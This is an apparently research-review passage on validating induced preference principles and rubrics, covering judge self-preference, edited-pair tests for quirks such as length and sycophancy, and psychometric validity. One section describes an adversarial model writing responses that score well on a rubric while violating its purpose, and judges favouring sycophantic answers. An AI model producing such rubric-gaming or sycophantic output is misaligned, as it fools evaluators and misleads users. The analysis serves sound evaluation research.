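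Judges can treat their own model's answers differently for reasons other than favouritism. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined answers based on supplied documents, some of which contained a planted false claim. Among answers that avoided the false claim, judges flagged those from their own model 4.3 percentage points less often than other judges did. The paper attributes this difference to a mismatch between the labels, which recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, and the judges, which checked its use of sources more broadly.

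### The same circle in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this problem for several years. They traditionally pay people to decide which documents are relevant to a query, but language models can now do this far more cheaply. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned of "circularity", since a model that can judge relevance could also rank the documents. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) noted that the size of the resulting biases was still largely unknown.

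A test of 75 search systems at TREC 2024, a research evaluation campaign, seemed to support using language models as judges. The test used UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model judge relevance, and the ranking based on its judgements closely matched the one based on human judgements. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 minus twice the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, was 0.89, so they disagreed on about one pair in 18. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges for ranking systems.

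Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed this. Much of the correlation came from weak systems that any method could identify, and the correlation among the best 20 systems was only 0.51. They also simulated every system using UMBRELA's judgements to reorder its results. Among the top 60 systems, the correlation with human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's judgements but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones.

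The reordering improved the systems' results as judged by people. UMBRELA's judgements contained useful information about relevance, but they stopped being a good measure once the systems had used them. People judged only 27 queries, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the inflated scores are hard to dismiss.

OpenRubrics has a similar structure when its labels come from AI, because the same language model writes and checks each rubric. The model can't match human labels just by being consistent with itself, but when the labels come from a related model, nothing in the process has to match a human judgement.

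### A different model for each job

Using unrelated models for labelling, discovery, voting and execution reduces direct self-preference and exposes principles that only the model that wrote them can interpret. If an unrelated judge scores well above its own baseline when given a constitution, as the Claude models did, the principles must contain information that another model can use. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for generating questions to evaluate written reports, uses separate Claude and Llama models for similar protection. It warns that circularity can also arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or a similar prompt.

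But models from different companies may still share preferences. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that judges built from search-ranking models rated their own ranking model highest, followed by others in its family. Judges that didn't reason step by step also preferred other families of non-reasoning models to a family of reasoning models. Dietz and colleagues add that some bias may remain even if one family is reserved for evaluation, because models learn from overlapping text.

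The leakage study contains a possible example. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student. This could mean that neither favours its own students, or that they have similar biases and so favour each other's students as well as their own. A score based on the difference between two judges can't distinguish these explanations.

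Using several judges helps with biases that they don't share. Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system under test. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a panel from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Clifford and colleagues suggest that when a pair's outcome changes with the executor or the voter, people can inspect the pair and revise the principles that caused the disagreement.

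Human labels are the more independent check if people choose before they see a model's answer. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw the model's judgement first tended to agree with it, even when it was wrong. Independent labels don't remove every shared bias, though, because companies train judge models on human preferences. If people favour longer answers and every judge has learned to do the same, changing the judge will not reveal the bias.

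## Tests that vary the responses, the annotators or the dataset

Researchers have to change something other than the judge to expose a bias that people and judge models share. They can generate labels from a known rule, edit the responses, or use different annotators or datasets. These tests still rely on choices between responses, but they remove some of the regularities that ordinary held-out pairs share with the training pairs.

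### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody knows the true reasons behind the labels in a real dataset. Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem by creating three small datasets whose labels followed rules of their own choosing. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The first was the dataset with arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The second used rules that most people and language models accept, such as choosing truthful answers over false ones. For the third, the researchers reversed the labels of the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo then tried to reproduce the labels:

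| Planted rules | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Widely accepted | 100% | 92.2% |
| Widely accepted, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

These scores are on the same 30 pairs that ICAI had learned from. With the accepted rules, the judge got every label right without a constitution and did slightly worse with one, so its score can't be used to tell whether ICAI recovered the rules. Someone has to read the constitutions to check that, and Findeis and colleagues report that the constitutions often correspond closely to the planted rules.

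The team also varied the number of principles in the constitution for the arbitrary rules. Agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. All the labels came from three rules, but ICAI needed about five principles to cover those rules reliably. The length of a constitution is therefore a poor guide to how many considerations determined the labels.

Failure in this test would be evidence against the method, not against any particular principle. If ICAI often missed a planted preference for cats, a principle's absence from a real constitution would be weak evidence that the data lacked that preference. Success is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't validate a constitution induced from Arena votes, because the synthetic pairs were easier than real ones. Each pair came from a single rule that fits in a short sentence, with no competing rules.

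A harder version would base the labels on a quirk that correlates with a value. Researchers could generate labels that always prefer the longer response, using pairs where the longer response is usually also more accurate, and see which attribute the method identifies. If it produced "prefer the more accurate response", the same principle in a real constitution would be much less credible. Such tests are cheap because they need no human labels. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one of their synthetic runs cost about five cents.

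### Editing one attribute at a time

To test a real principle, researchers can change the attribute it names and collect new choices. For "prefer the longer response", they could lengthen a response without changing anything else, then ask people which version they prefer. If the longer version wins only about half the time, length probably just correlated with whatever the annotators were responding to. If it wins much less than half the time, the principle has the direction wrong.

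Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs like this for five features common in text from language models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, with responses from GPT-4o. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The study tested these models rather than induced principles, but the same pairs would work for either.

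Overall, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, usually by choosing the version with more of the feature, and about 15% of the time for lists. The language model judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so people may have had a mild preference for or against sycophancy.

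The reward models were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. An induction method could have turned either pattern into a principle. On the edited pairs, human choices were more strongly associated with lists than the training labels were, but less favourable to jargon. Lists seem to influence people directly, whereas jargon may have been preferred in the original data because it accompanied something else, such as expertise.

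A weakness of that comparison is that the people who judged the edited pairs had not labelled the training data, and may have different tastes from those who had. Passing the test also shows only that lists affect people's choices. People might still agree, on reflection, that an answer reads better as prose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They rewrote responses that had already lost a comparison so that each showed one of the five features, and trained the models on pairs in which the rewritten versions also lost. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The training penalized every feature, even though the models' preference for lists had already been close to people's. Deleting a principle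 because it looks like a quirk can likewise remove a preference that people share.

### Rewrites that change too much

It is hard to change one attribute of a response without changing others. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a sentence about how exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Their longer version adds examples of exercises, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses more technical language. Someone might prefer it for the extra information, or reject it for the wording, without caring about length.

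A partial remedy comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, whose procedure Bharadwaj and colleagues used to make their pairs. Language models tend to make other changes while rewriting, such as fixing typos. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first to remove the attribute and then to restore it, or the other way round. They compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ with the attribute present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$), the estimated effect for a response that had the attribute is

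$$R\big(q, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(q, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1 extra point for a positive tone and 2 for having no typos, and a positive response with typos scores 5. A language model rewrites it in a negative tone and also fixes the typos, so the score becomes $5 - 1 + 2 = 6$. Compared with the original, a positive tone appears to lower the score by 1 point. Rewriting the new version in a positive tone raises the score to 7. Neither rewrite has typos, so the 1-point difference between them is the true effect of tone.

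Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two conditions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. Fixing typos probably meets the first condition, because a language model does it whichever direction it rewrites in. The changes that come with rewriting for length are less likely to meet it, since a model may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one, and these changes won't cancel out.

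The wording of the editing instruction also matters. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" specify different edits. Induced principles are often as vague as "more helpful". To test "prefer the response with the more practical advice", a researcher has to choose one meaning of "practical", and a poor result may be evidence only against the principle under that meaning.

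Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* why it is hard to edit an answer's quality and its superficial features separately. Making an answer clearer may change its length, and changing its style may affect its content. In their training method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Crome doesn't try to edit superficial features. Instead, it matches pairs of existing answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, because neither answer is relevant. This should teach a reward model not to favour an answer for its length or polish.

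The method produced more robust reward models. One based on Gemma-2-9B scored 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method called RRM. It also did better than both on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect quality, such as paraphrases and added comments.

However, Crome doesn't test what people care about, because it collects no new human choices. A language model selects which attributes matter, and the better version is automatically labeled as preferred. The ties are also an assumption, since a person shown two irrelevant answers might reasonably prefer the one without dangerous advice. Researchers could use Crome's edits to test an induced principle, but they would have to ask people to choose between the edited responses.

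### Holding out people, prompts or models

Researchers can also use existing labels. Instead of splitting the pairs at random, they can keep all the pairs from certain annotators, topics or response models out of training to see whether a principle depended on them.

| What researchers hold out | A principle may fail because it relied on | Other possible reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Some annotators | Habits of particular people | The new people have different values or label less consistently |
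| Some kinds of prompt | Topics common in the training pairs | The value matters only for certain topics |
| Some response models | The style of a model that often wins | The remaining responses are closer in quality |
| A whole dataset | The website, the instructions or any of the above | Any of the above |

Splits by response model deserve more attention because a model's style is correlated with its quality. Suppose one strong model always uses headings and wins 75% of its comparisons, but the headings don't affect annotators' choices. In pairs where only one response has headings, the strong model wrote that response 60% of the time. "Prefer the response with headings" then matches $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of the labels, and a random split gives the same score on held-out pairs. If researchers hold out the strong model and score the principle only on pairs between other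 models, agreement falls to 50%.

The case for splitting by annotator comes from older research on language understanding. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. The language model BERT could often identify the most productive writers from their text. It also answered more questions correctly when the input included the writer's identity. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

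Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by writers whose work it had not seen. They made five such test sets from OpenBookQA, each with questions by five less productive writers. Accuracy on all five was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size, though the exact figures are uncertain because the sets contained only about 40 to 130 questions. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups of unseen writers and rose for others.

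Some writers may just have asked harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out one productive writer's questions at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. On OpenBookQA and a second dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. A few examples would not have helped so much if the questions had been inherently difficult. On the third dataset, MNLI, performance barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there.

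The same check would work for induced principles. If a constitution does badly on a new group, researchers could add a few of that group's labels to the data and induce the constitution again. A clear improvement on the group's other labels would show that the first constitution had missed a regularity in the group's choices, but not whether that regularity is a value or a quirk. If agreement stayed low, the labels might be noisy or the pairs hard to judge.

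Preference annotators usually choose between texts that someone else wrote, so their personal habits have less opportunity to affect the data. That may be why the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues lost less than three points on unseen labelers. Arena is closer to the older datasets, because its voters write their own prompts.

### Transfer between users and groups

Clifford and colleagues use "transferability" to mean whether different language models apply a constitution in the same way. Findeis and colleagues also looked at transfer between people. They chose two Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 labels and one with nine, and induced a constitution from each person's labels.

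| Labels to reproduce | User's own constitution | No constitution | Other user's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12) | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B (9) | 94.4% | 88.9% | 79.6% |

Each user's own constitution reproduced that user's labels best, which Findeis and colleagues take as a sign that the constitutions captured individual differences. But its lead over the other user's constitution was only a little over one label in each case. There was also no separate test set, so each constitution did best on the labels it was induced from. The same pattern could appear if one person's labels were split in two and attributed to two imaginary users. A fairer comparison would induce one constitution from half of a user's labels and another from someone else's labels, then score both on the first user's remaining labels.

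The study of demographic groups used PRISM. Earlier research on PRISM had found that people born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually highly, while people born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which Group A had preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b. They again scored the constitutions on the same pairs used to induce them.

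| Labels to reproduce | Group A's constitution | No constitution | Group B's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80) | 37.9% | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Group A's constitution did worse than chance on Group B's labels, by more than sampling error would usually explain with 80 pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that Group A liked Mistral-7b because it was concise, while Group B's constitutions often included a preference for more detailed descriptions.

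The selection of pairs also allows another explanation. Mistral-7b wrote the preferred response in all of Group A's pairs, so an accurate description of its style could reproduce all 30 labels even if the group had no distinctive values. Similarly, Group B's constitution may describe what distinguishes Llama-2-7b from other models. Researchers could test this by applying Group A's constitution to pairs in which people from other regions preferred Mistral-7b's response. If it fitted those pairs equally well, it would be describing the model rather than the group.

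Findeis and colleagues used proper test sets to compare the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data. Constitutions induced from one kind of label did not appear to transfer well to the other. All those from the harmlessness data included principles against promoting illegal actions, while those from the helpfulness data often concerned a helpful tone and engaging the user. The annotators had followed different instructions for the two kinds of data, and many of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit harmful answers. So we should expect poor transfer even if each constitution described its own labels perfectly.

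### Different values or a bad principle

Transfer may not reliably separate values from quirks. Srivastava and colleagues build a similar separation into their theory by assuming that the link between true quality and reward would stay the same with a different labeller, while the links between quality and superficial features might change. That assumption is plausible for factual accuracy, but less so for tone, brevity or how to discuss religion.

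Suppose one group of annotators chooses the briefer response 80% of the time and another group does so 30% of the time. The principle "Prefer the briefer response" would describe the first group well and the second poorly. If each group contributed half of a dataset's labels, the principle would match 55% of the labels and might look like a weak quirk, even though many of the annotators could sincerely value brevity.

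Quirks can also transfer between datasets. The principle favouring overly long responses beat chance on both Arena and PRISM, so moving it from one to the other would not have exposed it. A principle favouring flippant jokes may reflect a reasonable preference on Reddit, but it would fail if researchers moved it to the Anthropic data.

A better design would vary only the people. Both groups would label the same pairs under the same instructions, and researchers would hold out some labels from each. Suppose Group A's constitution scores 80% on the labels it was induced from, 68% on Group A's held-out labels and 60% on Group B's. Of the apparent 20-point gap between the groups, 12 points come from overfitting and 8 from differences between their labels. Those 8 points could still reflect less consistent labelling in Group B. Having the same people label some pairs twice would help to measure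 that consistency.

Researchers could then show both groups edited pairs. If Group A prefers a shorter version of the same answer and Group B doesn't, the groups differ in how they respond to brevity itself. If neither group prefers it, the principle probably named a feature that only accompanied the real reason for Group A's choices. A consistent difference on the edited pairs would be good evidence that the groups want different things, or at least that their choices differ for a consistent reason. It would also support keeping two constitutions instead of looking for one that fits both.

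### Applicability to other datasets

Roy and colleagues measure a simpler kind of transfer, which is whether a rubric's criteria even apply to prompts from another dataset. A criterion about code, for example, doesn't apply to a question about gardening. *Applicability* is the average share of a rubric's criteria that apply to a prompt. *Source specificity* is the difference between applicability on the dataset the rubric came from and on a different one:

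$$\Delta\text{App} = \text{App}_{\text{in}} - \text{App}_{\text{out}}$$

Roy and colleagues compared all the methods in this way only on UltraFeedback. There, 58% of the original PReMISE criteria applied to a typical prompt, and specificity was +7.5 percentage points. For ICAI, applicability was 63% and specificity was −4.6 points, so its criteria applied slightly more often to the other dataset. Roy and colleagues regard positive specificity as a strength because it suggests that the rubric has captured something distinctive about its source.

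The gap is less helpful for separating values from quirks, because it depends only on the prompts and not on which response anyone preferred. If the source dataset contained many health questions, a sound principle about medical emergencies and a foolish one would both have high specificity. "Prefer the longer response" applies to nearly every prompt in any dataset, so its specificity would be close to zero. Very low applicability in other datasets is still a useful sign that a principle may be too narrow to reuse.

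### Responses that satisfy the wording but not the intent

Ordinary preference pairs contain few responses that try to exploit a rubric, but training a model on the rubric rewards it for producing them. Roy and colleagues describe a vague rubric under which answers should be helpful, factual and clear. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows only 30 days.

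The *Verified Fool Rate* measures the risk that a response scores well on a criterion while violating its purpose. One language model writes responses designed to do this. A judge model scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, checks those that received at least 7. The rate is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and, according to the third model, violated the criterion's purpose. A high rate counts against using the criterion as a reward, even if the criterion predicts existing labels well.

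The average rates ranged from about 30% for Auto-Rubric to 52% for ICAI. The original PReMISE rubrics had a rate of 46.4%. Roy and colleagues then revised the rubrics' wording, for example by stating when a criterion applies or what it should not reward, and accepted a change only if it made the criterion harder to exploit without reducing agreement among judges. This reduced the rate to 36.0%. The improvement would not have shown up in the standard test, agreement with held-out preference labels, which only went from 65.0% to 64.9%.

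The rates depend on the models involved. A majority of three human raters confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the third model reported. If that share held for all the rubrics, about 34% of attempts against the original PReMISE rubrics would be confirmed violations, plus any that the model missed. A more capable attacker might also find weaknesses that this one did not.

A low rate doesn't make a principle a good standard, because the test doesn't check whether the criterion's purpose is worthwhile. "Prefer the longer response" is a quirk, but it could get a better result than "Prefer the response that gives sound reasons". A response padded with repetition fully satisfies the length criterion, so that criterion is difficult to exploit, whereas a response can sound well reasoned and be wrong.

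## Validation against a standard outside the labels

A principle can be hard to exploit, transfer between datasets and pass tests with edited responses, yet still be one that no AI system should follow. To judge whether a system should follow it, researchers need an *external criterion*, a measure of quality or value that doesn't come from the labels used for induction. In the 1950s, psychologists who designed tests debated how to choose such measures, and most of their distinctions also apply to induced principles.

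### New cases and the purpose of a test

The MMPI is a personality questionnaire long used in psychiatry. The developers of its Pd scale derived and cross-validated the scale on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. *Cross-validation* means checking a scoring key on cases that were not used to build it. It can show that the key still works on similar patients, but not what the scale measures. Later studies found high Pd scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, ask the reader to write a definition that covers both groups.

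Held-out agreement is cross-validation in this sense. Whether it is also validation depends on what the principles are for. To study *criterion validity*, an investigator gives people a test, independently measures what the test is meant to predict, and calculates how closely the two correspond. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. Labels are a good criterion if the principles are needed only to produce more labels.

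*Construct validity* is at issue when no available criterion fully captures the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Reporting that correlation needs no further justification, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because there are rival explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test also correlates with peers' ratings of the students' tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes more plausible and ambition less so.

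Cronbach and Meehl's correlation between a test and sweating needs no further support until someone claims that the test measures anxiety. Likewise, an agreement score needs no further support until someone reads the principles as a statement of what annotators valued. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers validate an inference from a test rather than the test itself, so a constitution can be valid for predicting labels but invalid as a reward.

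*Incremental validity* is what a measure adds to the information people already have. A constitution has incremental validity if a judge model matches the external criterion better with the constitution than without it. Measuring this requires the baseline without principles, as the held-out test does.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement with held-out labels is near the reliability end, because the training and test labels come from the same source.

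Agreement between different methods is *convergent* evidence. Campbell and Fiske also want *discriminant* evidence, that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. A 1934 study of schoolchildren shows why. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on the method than on the trait.

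The same check would work on a constitution. Suppose it contains one principle about accuracy and another about clarity. The judge model's votes on accuracy should match the verdicts of professional fact-checkers more closely than they match its own votes on clarity. If they don't, its votes on both principles probably reflect a single overall impression.

### A model of the judge, scored twice

A much older kind of induction shows what an external criterion can add. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had placed 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic using only their MMPI profiles. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the profile's 11 scores. Each formula was a readable summary of one person's judgements, and he derived it without using the patients' diagnoses.

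Because Goldberg had the diagnoses, he could score each formula against the clinician it imitated and also against the thing the clinician was trying to judge. The typical formula correlated 0.77 with its clinician. The correlations with the diagnoses were much lower:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
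| Typical formula fitted to one clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The formulas did slightly better than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg built each formula from half the patients and tested it on the other half, 86% of the formulas beat their clinician, and 72% still did when built from only 86 patients. He explains that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they apply their own strategy inconsistently, while a formula always applies it the same way.

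An equation that Goldberg adapts from earlier work separates the two kinds of success:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

Here $R_s$ is how well the formula predicts the clinician, and $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis. $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and $C$ accounts for any of the clinician's accuracy that a linear formula misses. With typical values of 0.68 for $G$ and 0.46 for $R_e$, the formula's correlation with the diagnosis is 0.31.

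$R_s$ is the counterpart of held-out agreement, and it doesn't appear in the equation for the formula's validity. A formula could perfectly predict the clinician it models and still diagnose badly if the clinician relied on the wrong scores. Goldberg also found that clinicians whose ratings were easier to predict were no more accurate.

So induced principles could be better than the labels they came from. If annotators value accuracy but sometimes slip, a judge model that consistently applies "prefer the accurate answer" will correct some of their slips, but each correction will count as a miss on the held-out test. Detecting the improvement requires an external criterion. The model can correct only random errors this way. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. Similarly, if annotators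 shared a preference for longer answers, the induced principles would reproduce it.

Pooling the clinicians' ratings helped more than modelling one clinician, and modelling the pooled ratings didn't help further. This suggests that, for preference data, several labels per pair may help as much as a readable set of principles.

The criterion needs the same scrutiny. In testing, a criterion is contaminated if the people who set it had already seen the test results. Goldberg marks only three of his seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated". The typical clinician's correlation with the diagnosis was between 0.15 and 0.20 in those three groups and between 0.20 and 0.43 in the other four. The groups differed in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if some of the diagnoses had been based partly on the same profiles as the ratings.

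### Rubrics that people write

The most direct comparison for an induced rubric is a rubric that people wrote without seeing the labels. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides such rubrics for 1,147 preference pairs from existing benchmarks. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no questions about what a good response must do, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. The annotators worked from the prompt alone, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to a response they liked. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six items.

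Seven judge models then chose between the responses with no rubric, with one they had generated themselves, and with the human one. These are four of them:

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the judges' own rubrics. More computation did not close the gap. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of four slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two items from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

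The accuracy figures still measure agreement with preference labels, but they are more informative than usual because the rubric writers never saw the responses and the labels came from other datasets. The rubrics and labels agree on about 85% of pairs, which is good evidence that the rubric writers and the original annotators were both responding to something real about quality. The choice of pairs inflates this figure somewhat. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the rejected response was much longer, better formatted or more confident, so they favoured cases where the original annotators had not been swayed by those features. That choice also explains how some judges could do worse than chance without a rubric.

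Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. *Rubric recall* is the share of human items that at least one generated item matches. The *hallucination rate* is the share of generated items that match no human item. For example, a human rubric might have five items and a model's rubric 12. If three of the model's items match two of the human items, and the rest match none, recall is 40% and the hallucination rate is 75%. The Auto-Rubric method's actual results were similar, at 40.4% and 76.2%. CheckEval had the highest recall of the five methods, at 53.8%, perhaps because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen.

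"Hallucination" is a harsh name for this measure, since an unmatched item may be a sensible criterion that the annotators left out. Other evidence suggests, however, that many unmatched items are not sensible criteria. In a separate comparison, 17.9% of the models' criteria got the lowest rating for how necessary they were to the request, compared with 10.1% of the human criteria.

These results don't show how good induced principles are, because the models wrote their rubrics from the prompt without preference labels, even when they used methods such as Auto-Rubric that can learn from labels. Researchers could use RubricBench to measure this by inducing a constitution from preference pairs, having a judge apply it to these prompts, and calculating its recall. They would need to exclude any pairs that RubricBench had borrowed from the same dataset.

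High recall would be evidence that the principles are a good standard, if the rubric writers judge this well, but it would be much weaker evidence about the original annotators. The human rubrics are also open to dispute. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate and avoid guessing, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that assumed 3%. The human rubric guards against invented facts, but many users would have welcomed an estimate that clearly stated its assumption.

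A judge model can reach a bad verdict even with a good rubric. In one case, the judge noted that a response had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. If an induced constitution scores badly against an external criterion, the judge model may therefore be the cause. Running the same judge with a human-written rubric shows how much of the shortfall comes from the judge.

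### Reasons that annotators write down

Some datasets, such as Community Alignment and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, record annotators' explanations, which researchers can read to learn what the annotators cared about. Cronbach and Meehl recommend this kind of evidence. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical ability, but watching students shows that many misread the questions, a low score may reflect misreading rather than weak mathematical ability.

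A good comparison would hide the annotators' comments from the model that induces the principles. People who haven't seen the principles would then sort the comments by the reason the annotator gave. For each principle, researchers could compare the comments on pairs it decides with the comments on other pairs. If "prefer the more accurate response" describes a real reason, annotators should mention accuracy more often when one response is clearly more accurate than when the responses differ only in length.

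Movva and colleagues made a partial check of this kind by comparing annotators' explanations with the features their method had found. A stricter version would count an explanation only if it matches the principle on whether the feature makes a response better or worse.

Written reasons share some errors with the labels. The same person supplies both within minutes, so a mistake about the facts will affect both. Annotators may also justify a choice in the words of their instructions. If NVIDIA's annotators mention correctness more often than clarity, they may care more about correctness or may only be repeating the handbook's ranking. Comments from people who weren't given the handbook would help show which.

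A reason missing from an annotator's comment is weaker evidence than a stated one. Few people would write "I chose this because it was longer", even if length had influenced them; they would be more likely to call the response thorough. An edited pair can show whether annotators still prefer a longer response when the extra length adds no content, and the comment shows how the annotator interpreted the length.

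### Whether people accept a principle

Researchers can also ask people whether they accept an induced principle, but people need more than its wording to judge it. ICAI's principle about "creativity and clarity", for example, sounds harmless but can favour answering a harmful request.

People should therefore see a principle's consequences before they decide on it. One way is to show them pairs where the principle and a plausible rival choose different responses. Another is to have a language model write 16 answers to a prompt and let the judge model pick the one that best satisfies the principle. This takes little compute and gives a rough preview of what training on the principle would encourage. For example, if "prefer the more thorough response" keeps selecting answers three times as long as anyone would read, people will see the problem before a model is trained on the principle.

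Many people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Campbell and Fiske mention this tendency, called acquiescence, as an effect of the method that can be mistaken for a result. If 85% of people accept "prefer the more detailed response" but 60% of a similar group accept "prefer the more concise response", much of the support for either principle comes from willingness to agree. A study of endorsement should include opposites like these, along with some principles that the induction program rejected.

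Endorsement is evidence of different things depending on who gives it. If the original annotators accept a principle as a reason for their choices, that supports the claim that they cared about it, but doesn't prove it, because annotators who were swayed by a response's length may sincerely endorse accuracy as their reason. The claim requires both tests with edited responses, which can show that a feature influenced the annotators, and endorsement, which can show that they consider that influence legitimate.

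Endorsement by the people an AI system will affect, who are often not the annotators, helps show whether a principle is a good standard. For the college admissions chatbot, researchers would need to ask low-income applicants in particular whether they endorse a principle that leaves out the Pell Grant. A majority vote among all users would repeat the original problem, so the study should record how much each person stands to gain or lose.

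Endorsement is useful because its likely errors run in the opposite direction from those in choices. Choices tend to overstate how much people like flattery and polish, while surveys tend to understate it because people like to appear sensible. Cronbach and Meehl cite experiments in which test scores changed when people were told to try to impress an employer. A principle that does well on both choices and surveys has passed two tests with quite different weaknesses.

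### Principles from public deliberation

People can also write the principles themselves, before seeing an induced list. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 paper by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for public consultation. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on a constitution that Anthropic had written.

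The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. The experiment involved no induced principles, but researchers could extend it to test them by training a third model on an induced constitution and a fourth on a constitution induced from shuffled labels, keeping everything else the same. They would then test all four models for accuracy, bias and safety, and have people judge them without knowing which was which. If the third model did no better than the fourth, the content of the labels would have produced no improvement that the tests or judges could detect.

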